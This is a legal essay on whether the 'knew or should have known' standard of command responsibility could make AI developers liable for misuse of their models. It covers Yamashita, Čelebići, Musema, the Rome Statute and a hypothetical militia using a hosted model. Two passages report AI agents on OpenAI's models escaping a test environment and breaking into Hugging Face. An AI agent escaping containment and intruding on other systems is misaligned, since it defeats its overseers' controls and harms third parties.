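# Could the "knew or should have known" standard of command responsibility apply to AI developers?

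## The doctrine of command responsibility and the question about AI developers

Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is a doctrine of international criminal law. It makes a military or civilian superior criminally liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The superior need not have ordered the crime, joined in it or wanted it. He is at fault because he had the power to stop his subordinates, or at least to have them punished, and did not use it.

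Courts developed the doctrine for armies. More recently, people have asked whether its standard could apply to AI developers, the companies that train AI models and release them or sell access to them. A large developer offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to many people it knows nothing about. Some of them use it to do harm, which lawyers and engineers call downstream misuse. The developer often has some warning, and it could often cut off the user's access. A developer that has warning of misuse and could stop it, but does nothing, looks at first sight rather like a commander who lets his troops commit crimes.

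Reported military uses of AI have made the comparison between commanders and AI developers less fanciful. Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, points to reports that armed forces used Claude, a general-purpose model made by the American company Anthropic, to support operations linked to Iran and earlier efforts to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. She argues that command responsibility and the related rule on aiding and abetting were not designed for a world in which decisions about force run through private companies' software. She would keep the existing law but have courts interpret control, knowledge and foreseeability with such systems in mind. She does not work out what each would then require of a developer, which is most of the difficulty.

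### What a prosecutor has to prove

Suppose a colonel's soldiers have begun to shoot prisoners. To convict the colonel, a prosecutor must first prove the soldiers' crime. The prosecutor must also prove that the colonel had effective control over the soldiers, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. His rank is evidence of that control but does not settle the question. The mental element, or mens rea, requires that the colonel knew of the shootings or that the law of the particular court does not excuse his ignorance. Finally, he must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures open to him, such as arresting the men or reporting them to a military prosecutor.

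Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, lists control, knowledge and failure to act as the three elements of command responsibility, and treats the subordinate's crime as a precondition. He adds that preventing and punishing crimes are separate duties. A colonel who prevents a second shooting but does not punish the first can therefore still be guilty.

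Lawyers disagree about whether, at the International Criminal Court, the superior's failure must have had some causal effect on the crime. They also disagree about whether the superior shares liability for the crime itself or commits a separate offence, dereliction of duty. The second view would be easier to extend. Coco observes that a separate offence could grow into a broader legal duty to take feasible steps against certain crimes, including crimes that involve AI, though he thinks this might require a good deal of new law.

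### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The idea of command responsibility goes back at least to 1474, when a tribunal in the Holy Roman Empire condemned the knight Peter von Hagenbach over crimes that, in its view, a knight had a duty to prevent. The modern doctrine starts with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War, and whose troops committed atrocities against civilians and prisoners of war. According to the International Crimes Database's entry on *Yamashita v. Styer*, an American general appointed a commission of five Army officers to try Yamashita for failing in his duty to control his troops. On 7 December 1945 the commission sentenced him to hang, and he was executed on 23 February 1946.

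Between those dates Yamashita petitioned the United States Supreme Court. According to the summary reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, the Court held that the law of war requires an army commander to take appropriate measures within his power to keep his troops from violating it, and that he may be held personally responsible if he does not and violations follow. The Court left it to the five officers to decide whether Yamashita had done enough. It did not specify how much a commander must know to be held responsible, even though Yamashita's lawyers had argued that American attacks had broken his communications and that he knew little of what his men were doing. Much of the doctrine's later history consists of attempts to settle that question.

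States made one attempt to define the standard in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect the victims of war. The second paragraph of *Article 86* (1977), in the International Committee of the Red Cross's edition, says that a subordinate's breach does not clear his superiors if they failed to do everything feasible to prevent or repress it when they knew, or had "information which should have enabled them to conclude", that he was committing it or was going to. The drafters framed this as the denial of an excuse and left open whether the penalty should be criminal or only disciplinary.

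The United Nations Security Council used shorter wording when it set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994. Article 7(3) of the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute and the matching article of the Rwanda statute apply to a superior who "knew or had reason to know". Coco also places the doctrine in customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

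The 1998 *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (ICC), the treaty that founded the court, sets two standards for command responsibility. Under Article 28(a), military commanders and people who effectively act as such are liable if they knew of their subordinates' crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". Article 28(b) covers all other superiors. For them, the prosecutor must show that the superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and that the crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. The chief executive of an AI company would ordinarily fall under Article 28(b), so the "should have known" standard would not apply and the prosecutor would have a harder test to meet.

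Even the civilian test is looser than the Court's usual one. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge for every crime "unless otherwise provided", and Article 28 does provide otherwise for the superior, though the subordinate who commits the crime must still meet the ordinary standard. Discussing autonomous weapons in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani counts Article 30 among the obstacles to convicting commanders, which seems too pessimistic about Article 28 itself. Prosecutors have still found the doctrine hard to use. The Court's best-known case under Article 28, against the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, ended in an acquittal on appeal in 2018.

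### Which crimes and which defendants

The doctrine is much narrower than its wording suggests. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies only to the four crimes that Article 5 places within the Court's jurisdiction. Genocide means killing or other listed acts with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder and torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious violations of the law of armed conflict. The fourth crime, aggression, hardly matters to a technology company because it applies only to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action.

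Most misuse of AI therefore falls outside the doctrine. Cloning voices to cheat pensioners is a crime, and so is poisoning someone with a chatbot's help, but international law does not provide for command responsibility for either. The ICC's prosecutor has not tried to widen the range of crimes the Court covers. In December 2025 (on the 3rd, according to the American Society of International Law, ASIL), the prosecutor's office issued a policy on crimes that people commit or facilitate by digital means. According to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*, hacking, fraud and identity theft stay outside the Court's jurisdiction unless they form part of one of its own crimes or facilitate one. Digital Watch knew of no public ICC case that focused on cyber-enabled crime. Cases must also be grave enough for the Court to admit them. The ICC Office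 of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), released earlier for public comment, explained that admissible cases often involve serious harm to large numbers of people.

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Command responsibility would not have applied, however careless OpenAI may have been, because a break-in of this sort is not a war crime. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that the conduct was criminal in substance but that no existing offence squarely fitted it.

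The Court also cannot try a company, because Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute gives it jurisdiction only over natural persons, meaning human beings. OpenAI or Google could not be a defendant, but one of their executives could. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor, in *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025), accepts this limit but promises to investigate crimes equally whether or not they arise from commercial activity. The office may also write to a company or its officers to make sure they know of their alleged involvement, which it calls "putting them on notice". An executive who had received such a letter would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

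National courts can try international crimes too. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* warns private companies that employees who purposefully facilitate such crimes may be individually responsible, and that technology providers, including suppliers of AI tools to armed forces, should take the risk of complicity into account. But this is accessory liability, liability for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. An accessory must have contributed to the crime, though Coco notes that an omission can count as a contribution. A superior is instead liable because he had control over the people who committed the crime and failed to prevent it or punish them.

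### Applying the law, stretching it and copying it

People who ask whether command responsibility could cover AI developers may mean any of three things, and the answers need not agree.

The question may be about the law as it stands. Answering it then means comparing each element of command responsibility with what developers do. The technology's novelty alone is no defence. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor takes the view that the Rome Statute is neutral about technology, so its existing text covers people who commit or facilitate its crimes by digital means.

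The question may instead be whether judges could stretch the doctrine to cover a relationship that it does not now cover. Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute is an obstacle, because it requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy, and requires them to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. It is not always clear whether a judge is interpreting the law or stretching it. The prosecutor's draft cites Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a judge of the Yugoslavia tribunal, for the test that the existing law must have been reasonably capable of applying to the facts, even if no court had yet applied it to similar facts. Coco gives the example of a rule that would make commanders answer for every failure of an AI system, whatever their intent or oversight. He accepts that lawmakers might choose such a rule, but thinks that reading it into existing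 law could be a stretch.

Alternatively, the question may be whether legislators should copy the standard into domestic law. The rule against analogy does not bind them, so they can extend the standard to fraud or hacking. They can also apply it to companies. Slabe proposes a similar offence without relying on command responsibility. A company would commit it if an AI system that the company developed and deployed caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Whether such laws would be wise is a question of policy, not of interpreting Article 28.

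Legislators would also have to choose between criminal and civil liability. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must usually prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison or a fine. In a civil case, the injured person sues, in common-law countries need only show that the claim is more likely true than not, and normally receives money. Slabe objects that damages only move money between two parties and do not mark the conduct as wrong, whereas a conviction publicly condemns it and can support an order to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision. Civil courts routinely apply a "should have known" standard when they award damages for negligence, but the standard is exceptional in criminal law because it allows the state to punish a person for something he did not know. A civil judgment that a developer should have known of a danger is therefore weak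 evidence that anyone there is criminally liable.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Under any of these rules, much depends on how the developer distributes its model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can log those requests, scan them for signs of crime, suspend accounts, or quickly change the model for everyone. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone can download them, run the model on a private machine, and retrain it, even to remove its safeguards. The developer receives no logs of this use and cannot recall the copies.

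The same request from the same criminal can thus leave a record on the developer's computers in one case and none in the other. Before release, the two kinds of developer are in much the same position, since both can test the model and decide not to publish it. In intermediate cases, a deployer (a business that builds the developer's model into its own product) stands between the developer and the public, and the developer may see the deployer's account but not the person typing.

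### A militia with a flagged account

In a hypothetical case, a militia is fighting a civil war in a country that has joined the ICC. One of its officers opens an account with an American developer and gives the developer's hosted model a mass of voter rolls, phone records and social media posts. He asks the model to list the members of one ethnic group by village, with their addresses, and it does. Fighters take the lists from house to house and kill the people they find. The developer's automated filters, which scan requests for signs of prohibited use, have flagged the account, but it is still open.

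These killings fall well within the doctrine's scope. Intentionally attacking civilians in a civil war is a war crime under Article 8(2)(e)(i) of the Rome Statute, and the murders may also be crimes against humanity if they are part of a widespread or systematic attack that follows from the militia's policy. The defendant would have to be an individual, perhaps the chief executive or the head of the team that reviews flagged accounts. The case would depend heavily on whether any employee had read the flag, how clearly it pointed to killing, and how many days passed before the fighters set out, all of which the example leaves open.

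It is less obvious who the subordinate would be. It might be the user, since the militia's men commit the murders and the developer can close the account they rely on. It might be the model, which the developer trained and can alter or switch off. Or it might be the company's own staff, who built the filters, run the service and take orders from its executives. The militia's commander is a superior in the traditional sense, and he would be liable on the usual terms whether or not his men had used an AI model. His guilt would not by itself clear anyone at the company, because more than one superior can be responsible for the same crime.

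## Who would be the developer's subordinate?

A prosecutor in the militia example would have to prove that an executive had effective control over the alleged subordinate, whether that was the user, the model or the company's staff. The leading judgment on effective control concerns a prison camp at Čelebići, in central Bosnia.

### Control and influence at Čelebići

In 1992 Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serb civilians at the camp, where guards killed, tortured and raped prisoners. The Yugoslavia tribunal tried three men as the guards' superiors. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp, though he had no formal written appointment. Hazim Delić was his deputy, and Zejnil Delalić commanded a formation of the Bosnian army. The trial judges convicted only Mucić as a superior, and the appeal judges upheld that result (ICTY, 2001).

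The appeal judges asked whether the superior had the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, even if no one had appointed him. A court may presume that someone with legal powers had real control unless the evidence shows otherwise. Mucić had no formal appointment, so the judges relied on what happened in the camp. He arranged transfers, sorted prisoners for release or further detention, and controlled the guards. His own defence said that discipline was far better when he was there.

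The prosecutors made a wider argument against Delalić, that substantial influence over the perpetrator, or over the body the perpetrator belonged to, could make someone a superior. The appeal judges reviewed the trials that followed the Second World War and found too little support for convicting anyone whose influence fell short of an ability to prevent or punish. Delić benefited from the same rule. He organised the camp's daily work and the guards feared him, but they may have feared him because he was intimidating, not because he was their superior. Six days after the appeal judgment, trial judges at the same tribunal found that Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, had "tremendous influence and power" and at times even issued orders, yet lacked effective control, according to extracts on the Case Matrix Network website.

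An ability to prevent the crime may not be enough either. The ICTY judges held that the superior's position must also make him senior to the perpetrator in some formal or informal hierarchy. They imagined two prison guards of equal rank, one of whom could stop the other by physical strength or force of personality. The stronger guard is not a superior, even if he stands by while the other commits a crime. This is a serious problem for treating a developer as a commander, because a developer's power over its users is also largely practical.

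### A steelworks, a tea factory and a radio station

Civilians can be superiors, but only if their control over their subordinates is similar to a military commander's. After the Second World War, a tribunal in the French zone of occupied Germany convicted managers of the Roechling steelworks over the mistreatment of forced labourers. One of them was Hermann Roechling's son-in-law, and prosecutors in the ICTY's Čelebići case cited his conviction to argue that personal influence could be enough. The judges disagreed because he was also works manager, dealt with the Gestapo about the factory's police and had appointed the police chief, so he had real power over the workers' conditions.

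The Rwanda tribunal applied the doctrine to a civilian workplace in its *Musema* trial judgment of 2000. Alfred Musema was the director of the Gisovu tea factory, and some of his employees took part in the massacres of Tutsi in 1994. The judges found that he could hire and dismiss employees, so he could have removed, or threatened to remove, anyone he identified as a killer. He could also have tried to stop employees from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms in attacks. But the judges did not treat him as the superior of the villagers who worked on tea plantations or of the rest of the local population, because the fact that they saw him as powerful did not prove that he controlled them.

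Ferdinand Nahimana helped found RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that urged its listeners to kill Tutsi. In 2007 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges upheld his conviction as the superior of the station's journalists and other staff, for broadcasts after 6 April 1994. They relied partly on evidence that he had once intervened to stop the station's broadcasts attacking United Nations peacekeepers, which suggested that he could have stopped others. The central crime was direct and public incitement to genocide. The judges did not treat the listeners as Nahimana's subordinates, and did not need to, because the staff committed this crime by broadcasting, whether or not any listener acted.

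So neither case made a superior responsible for customers or listeners. A prosecutor could still use *Musema* to argue that if the power to dismiss factory employees counts as control, even though dismissal is a mild penalty for genocide, the power to close a user's account may count too. The prosecutor could add that Musema was at fault partly for what he let people do with the factory's property, much as a developer lets people use its model. But these people were Musema's employees, and he had authority over them before any of them took a vehicle.

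### Users of a hosted model

A soldier has a duty to obey his colonel, who can discipline him by taking away his rank, pay or liberty. The militia officer has no such duty to the developer. He has agreed to its terms of use and can leave whenever he likes. If the developer suspends his account, he loses a tool but keeps his fighters and their rifles. He may also open an account under another name, switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model.

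The signs that courts look for also suggest that a developer lacks effective control over a militia that uses its AI. The ICC's trial judges listed these signs in the Bemba case (Spadaro, 2023, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*). They include the power to give orders and make sure that people follow them, to promote, remove or discipline members of the force, to send it into battle and withdraw it, and to control its money, weapons and communications equipment. A developer has, at most, some control over the equipment. The judges also named signs that control is absent, including the force's disregard of the accused's orders and another person's exclusive authority over it (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*). Both signs are present when a militia breaks the developer's ban on violent use while obeying its own commander.

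A prosecutor's best argument is that Čelebići requires only an ability to prevent *or* punish, and that the developer of a hosted model may have some ability to do both. If the fighters could not have found the houses without the lists, closing the account in time would have prevented the murders. As for punishment, the ICTY judges quoted an earlier ruling that a superior's material ability may consist of reporting to the competent authorities. A developer can report a user to the police, which might be enough on a literal reading.

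If the power to cut someone off or report them were enough to make a developer a commander, it would make commanders of many other people too. A landlord can lock out a tenant, a bank can freeze an account, and any witness can call the police. Nobody considers them commanders, because they have no rank over the criminal. The judges required seniority in a hierarchy, and an advantage in bargaining or technology is not that. There is a little room to argue otherwise, because the judges' example concerned people of "completely equal status", and a large developer is hardly the equal of someone with a twenty-dollar subscription.

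The Čelebići prosecutors also relied on the *Hostage* case, a post-war trial that seemed to make a commander answerable for people who were not his subordinates. The ICTY judges confined the case to commanders of occupied territory, whose authority is largely territorial and whom the law of war obliges to restore and ensure public order there. No comparable rule of international law puts a developer in charge of order among its users, even if its authority over its platform resembles a commander's authority over territory. Legislators could write such a rule for their own countries, but they would be creating a new duty, and it would be clearer to say so than to call the users subordinates.

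### Deployers and open-weight models

The developer has less control over the militia if the militia reaches the model through a deployer, such as a company that sells a mapping application built on it. The developer can cut off the deployer, along with all the deployer's other customers, but it may be unable to single out the militia officer. Čelebići allows for indirect subordination, so a general can be responsible for soldiers several ranks below him, but he must still have effective control over them. A sales contract between the developer and the deployer does not establish that control. Buchan and Tsagourias note that the judges in the Bemba case treated intermediaries who prevent a commander from exercising control as evidence against effective control.

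The deployer is closer to the officer than the developer is and may know his name, but he is the deployer's customer too, so the same objection applies. If the deployer is an army and the users are its own soldiers, there is a real hierarchy, but it belongs to the army, and the army's commanders would be liable under the ordinary rules of command responsibility.

A developer has no control over an open-weight model after releasing it. The ICTY judges cited an earlier ruling that a superior must have powers before he can fail to exercise them, and ICC judges have required control at least when the crimes were about to be committed. A prosecutor might reply that the developer had complete control until it published the weights, but that was control over a product, at a time when the militia may not have been planning anything. Whether publishing the weights was careless is a question for negligence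 or product liability law.

Because command responsibility depends on control, a developer that keeps logs and the power to intervene would be more exposed to liability than one that gives up both. This does little harm under current law, which probably treats neither developer as a superior of its users. But if legislators copied the standard into domestic law and treated users as developers' subordinates, developers would have a reason to release model weights, or at least to monitor customers less closely. Legislators would need a separate rule for the decision to release weights.

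### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An American court recently considered how much power a developer has over a model that its customer uses. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, unconstitutional retaliation for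 the company's speech.

A prosecutor could use the appeals ruling against a developer that claimed to have no power over its model once a customer had it. The ruling does not help show that the developer controlled the model's users. The government was concerned about what Anthropic might do to software that the armed forces relied on. Nobody had to decide whether Anthropic could give a soldier an order or punish him for a crime, and Anthropic plainly could not.

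The dispute suggests that Anthropic had little control over its customer. Anthropic asked for assurances, and the customer refused and then took action against the company. If a colonel had to ask his soldiers to promise not to commit crimes, and they could refuse and blacklist him, no court would find that he had effective control. Also, a finding of security risk is a prediction about what may happen, whereas a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that control existed at the time.

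### The model as a subordinate

If the developer's power is over the model, perhaps the model is the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias make the most careful argument of this kind, though about autonomous cyber weapons, which are programs that can select and attack targets in computer networks without an operator's help. They argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon resembles his relationship with his soldiers. Both the weapon and the soldiers work within an organised system of command and make their own decisions within limits that the system sets. The commander can instruct, monitor, correct and withdraw the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias consider this control, even though he exercises it by technical means and controls soldiers by personal and institutional ones.

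They recognise that this control can fail. A court would have to examine the facts if the weapon is inside a closed network where the commander cannot communicate with it, or if it works too fast for him to follow. They argue that a weapon that departs from its instructions has only processed the order in an unexpected way, not disobeyed it. But if it pursues a goal of its own outside the framework of command, the commander no longer has effective control and is not liable as its superior.

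Spadaro rejects the comparison. She points out that commanders can redirect or withdraw every kind of weapon, yet nobody proposes to treat ordinary weapons as subordinates. Control over a tool differs in kind from control over a person. Many of the signs of control in the Bemba list, such as promotion, discipline and a shared ideology, make sense only for people. Coco agrees that an AI system is a tool, and adds that effective control would in any case be harder to prove over a system that acts beyond real-time human oversight.

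Spadaro also argues that a superior cannot have effective control over a machine, because a superior must be able to punish subordinates or refer them to a prosecutor, and nobody can do either to a machine. This seems to demand too much. Under Čelebići, the ability to prevent a crime is enough without the ability to punish it, and a developer that can switch off a hosted model can prevent a good deal. Buchan and Tsagourias offer another answer based on Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which refers to repressing crimes. The judges in the Bemba case interpreted "repress" to include restraining and holding back, which someone could be doing by reprogramming a weapon or taking it out of service.

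The requirement that the subordinate commit a crime is much harder to get around. Spadaro and Coco both hold that a machine cannot have the intent and knowledge that most international crimes require. Spadaro reports Buchan and Tsagourias's reply that the outward act, such as an attack on civilians, is enough. They compare the machine to a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, but whose superior is still liable for failing to prevent what he did. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, while a machine never has the necessary mental state.

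Her argument is the stronger one, and the wording of the Rome Statute supports it. Article 25(3)(a) covers someone who commits a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Article 28 has no similar wording about subordinates, though the drafters evidently knew how to make one person liable when the other was not guilty. It is also hard to see how an AI model could commit a crime within the jurisdiction of a court that tries only human beings. That difficulty remains even if AI agents can have intentions, as some people may be willing to say of those that broke into Hugging Face, which acted with more independence than most weapons.

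A simpler difficulty in the militia example is that the model only compiled lists and did not kill anyone. Even if it were a subordinate, it would be at most an accomplice, and a prosecutor would have to show that it knew what the lists were for.

Even if Buchan and Tsagourias's argument prevailed, it would do little to help a prosecutor pursue a developer. They write about military commanders and expressly exclude manufacturers and developers, who in their view have no command relationship with the weapon and no link to the particular crimes. A programmer outside the chain of command could count as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, if he made the final programming decisions and shared control with the commander of the operation.

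In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss Lavender and Gospel, two systems that have recommended targets to the Israeli army in Gaza. They want judges to treat such systems as "digital subordinates" and to treat developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, each in charge of a different layer of the system. They reason that when software filters the possible targets before an officer sees them, the people who chose its training data and thresholds have already made part of the officer's decision. According to the press reports they cite, the army began to use Lavender widely once the system identified targets correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

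Scharf and Bazzy say that people away from the battlefield often have more influence over target selection than a field officer does. This describes well how designers affect a strike, but it fits the law of command poorly, because the Čelebići judges held that influence is insufficient. Scharf and Bazzy also accept that AI has no agency or intent, so they would place the duty to discipline on the people responsible for it. That avoids the absurdity of punishing software, but the AI they treat as a subordinate still has committed no crime of its own. The officer who approves the strike may have committed one, but a developer who cannot give him orders or punish him is not his superior.

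Their proposal works best for a developer inside the armed forces, who may have real authority over the people who use the system. A company that sells a general-purpose model is much further away, since it need not have chosen the targets, the acceptable error rate or the war. Scharf and Bazzy describe what they want as judicial adaptation of existing principles. A judge at the ICC would have to explain why it was not an extension by analogy, and the concession about intent would make that difficult. (Some lawyers would instead treat an AI as an employee in order to make the *company* liable, but that is a matter of domestic law and does not depend on command responsibility.)

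### The developer's own staff

A company's employees can be subordinates under the existing doctrine. A chief executive can usually direct, overrule and dismiss the head of the team that reviews flagged accounts, which is roughly the power Musema had over his factory workers. Reviewers who work for an outside contractor may also be subordinates if the executive can in fact direct them and have them removed, because informal and indirect control counts under Čelebići.

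A person's job title does little to establish whether they are a superior. The ICTY judges found that Delić was not a superior, although he was deputy commander of the camp. They also quoted a post-war ruling that a chief of staff has no command authority over subordinate units and can only bring their crimes to his general's attention. A safety researcher who can warn the chief executive about an account, but cannot close it or instruct the people who can, is in much the same position. Knowing more than anyone else would not by itself make him liable as a superior.

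This route works only if the employees have committed a crime themselves. Spadaro writes that a superior of people who develop or program autonomous weapons can be liable only if those people are also criminally responsible for the eventual war crime. That requires the right mental state, a causal link between their work and the crime, and a connection with the armed conflict. They need not have carried out the crime themselves, since a superior can also be responsible for subordinates who were accessories. Coco likewise accepts that a superior may answer for human subordinates who misuse AI. An executive who learned that his engineers were knowingly adapting a model to help an army select civilians for attack, and who let them continue, could therefore be liable.

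Article 28(b) applies only to activities within a civilian superior's responsibility and control, which would normally include reviewing accounts and adapting models for customers. If an engineer spent his leave fighting for the militia, his chief executive would not be responsible for what he did there, because it would not be company business. The Rwanda tribunal's statute had no such condition, but the *Musema* judges similarly limited the director's legal control to employees who were on the factory's premises or doing its work.

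Suppose a reviewer opens the flag on the militia's account, understands that the fighters will use the lists to kill people, and keeps the account open because the militia pays well. The reviewer may be guilty of knowingly assisting the murders. An executive who knew this and did nothing could be liable as the reviewer's superior, even without control over the militia. But if the reviewer misread the flag, or nobody opened it, the staff were careless and probably committed no international crime. The executive would then have no guilty subordinate inside the company, however badly he had supervised the staff.

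## What a superior must have known

A prosecutor who has found a guilty employee inside the company, or has persuaded a court that the militia's officer was the executive's subordinate, must still prove what the executive knew. "Knew or should have known" is a loose name for several tests. All of them are met if the superior actually knew that a subordinate had committed a crime, was committing one or was about to. They differ in how they treat a superior who did not know. At the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, he was liable if he "had reason to know". Under Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he "should have known". Under Article 28(b), any other superior is liable only if he "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes.

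Article 28(b) would ordinarily govern an AI company's chief executive, because selling software to an army would not make him a military commander. A prosecutor at the ICC could therefore lose even after proving that he was the officer's superior and that any careful person in his job would have discovered the planned killings.

A national court might be less lenient if it applied customary law. The Rwanda tribunal used "had reason to know" for civilians such as Musema and Nahimana. But in the Čelebići case, the ICTY's appeal judges thought it unclear whether customary law has the same elements for civilians as for soldiers, and left the question open because Delalić was not a superior. An executive therefore cannot safely ignore the tribunals' case law, which is also much more extensive than the ICC's.

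### Proving actual knowledge

Judges may infer from the circumstances that a superior knew of a crime, but they may not presume it. When pre-trial judges of the ICC (2009) sent Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial, they listed circumstances that had mattered in earlier cases, including the number of crimes, how long they went on, whether they followed a pattern, where the superior was and how he could communicate. Knowledge is also easier to prove if the superior belonged to an organisation with established systems for reporting and monitoring. The developer of a hosted model is likely to have such systems, and its logs may show whether an executive opened a file and when.

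Rank is also evidence of knowledge, but it is not enough alone. General Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, complained on appeal that his trial judges had inferred his knowledge from his position. The ICTY's appeal judges replied that the trial judges had permissibly treated his position as one indication among several. A chief executive's title would likewise support an inference that important warnings reached him. The prosecutor would have to prove what the executive himself knew and could not simply add together what different employees knew, although some courts allow that in cases against companies.

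### Whether a superior must look for crimes

Blaškić's case also produced a sharp disagreement about when ignorance excuses a commander. In 2000 his trial judges held that a commander who had exercised due diligence could rely on his ignorance of a crime, but not if that ignorance was "the result of negligence in the discharge of his duties", because he then had reason to know. On this reading, "had reason to know" meant much the same as "should have known".

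The appeal judges in the Čelebići case took a different view a year later. The prosecutors had argued that a superior has reason to know either when he has information that suggests crimes or when he lacks it because he seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The judges accepted only the first. They reasoned that Article 7(3) of the ICTY statute punishes a failure to act despite knowledge, and does not make neglecting to acquire knowledge a separate offence. A commander who never sets up a monitoring system may therefore deserve military discipline without necessarily being criminally liable.

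The prosecutors had relied on post-war trials in which judges spoke of a duty to know. The appeal judges answered that every defendant in those trials had some warning. Yamashita's troops had committed atrocities for almost eleven months. Field Marshal Wilhelm List, a defendant in the *Hostage* case, had received reports of the killings. Hermann Roechling had inspected his steelworks and could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms.

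In 2002 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges reached the same conclusion in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor. Their ruling appears in *Had reason to know standard*, a digest from IRMCT, the body that took over the two tribunals' remaining work. Bagilishema's trial judges had treated criminal negligence as a third basis of liability, in addition to knowledge and reason to know. The appeal judges called this an error of law. They warned that references to negligence were "likely to lead to confusion of thought" and said it would be unfair to convict anyone on a basis that international criminal law had not clearly defined. Two years later the appeal judges in Blaškić's case endorsed the warning and overruled his trial judges on the point. By then even the prosecutors had conceded that "had reason to know" did not include "should have known".

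An executive who was merely careless about monitoring would therefore be safe under the tribunals' test, but one who deliberately avoided the truth might not be. The Čelebići judges remarked that a court may presume knowledge if a superior had the means to obtain it but "deliberately refrained from doing so". They also held that information counts once it is available to the superior, even if he never reads it.

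### How much the information must reveal

Information can give a superior reason to know without describing any particular crime. The Čelebići judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. Nahimana argued that he could be liable only if he was fully aware of what his radio journalists were broadcasting. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges disagreed, and thought it irrelevant that nobody had denounced the broadcasts as criminal at the time. So an executive could not excuse himself by pointing out that no regulator had complained.

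The information must still point to the kind of crime charged. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison where guards beat detainees. A beating is torture only if it is inflicted for certain purposes, such as extracting a confession. In 2003 the appeal judges held that a superior who has heard only of beatings does not have reason to know of torture. He must also have some information, however general, that suggests the beatings have such a purpose. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges later applied similar reasoning to genocide, so a superior must know, or have reason to know, that his subordinates intend to destroy a group.

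The first sign of a grave crime may look to a developer like a minor one. If the developer learns that an officer is using an account to collect people's addresses without their consent, it knows of a breach of privacy. The officer's interest in one ethnic group might suggest a planned attack, particularly if he also discusses his fighters' movements. The developer would need still stronger evidence to infer genocidal intent.

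The *Strugar* case concerned how likely a crime must seem to a commander. Pavle Strugar's forces had already shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik when he sent them to attack Srđ, a hill above it. The trial judges found that he had notice of a "real and obvious prospect" that they would unlawfully shell the town again. They held that this was not enough before the attack began, because the risk had to be strong. In 2008 the appeal judges ruled that this was an error of law. According to the IRMCT digest, information is enough if it is sufficiently alarming to put the superior on notice of a risk and to justify further inquiry. The tribunal set a stricter test for convicting a commander of ordering a crime, which required him to be aware of a *substantial likelihood* that someone would commit it in carrying out his order.

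In another appeal in 2008, concerning the Bosnian army officers Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura, the judges held that a superior who knows of a group's past crimes does not necessarily know that the group will commit more. That knowledge may still be alarming enough to give him reason to inquire, especially if he left the crimes unpunished, since his subordinates are likely to take that as acceptance. A developer that had ignored the militia officer's earlier violations would be in a weaker position than one dealing with him for the first time.

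### Commanders and civilians at the ICC

Early drafts of the Rome Statute applied "should have known" to every superior. Amnesty International's *Amicus Curiae Observations on Superior Responsibility* (2009), a brief for the judges in the Bemba case, explains how the drafters came to treat civilians differently. At the Rome conference, the American representative objected that negligence was unsuitable for civilians and basically contrary to the usual principles of criminal law. The representative said negligence appeared justified for a military commander because he was in charge of "an inherently lethal force". The United States therefore proposed separate tests for military and civilian superiors, which other delegations widely supported.

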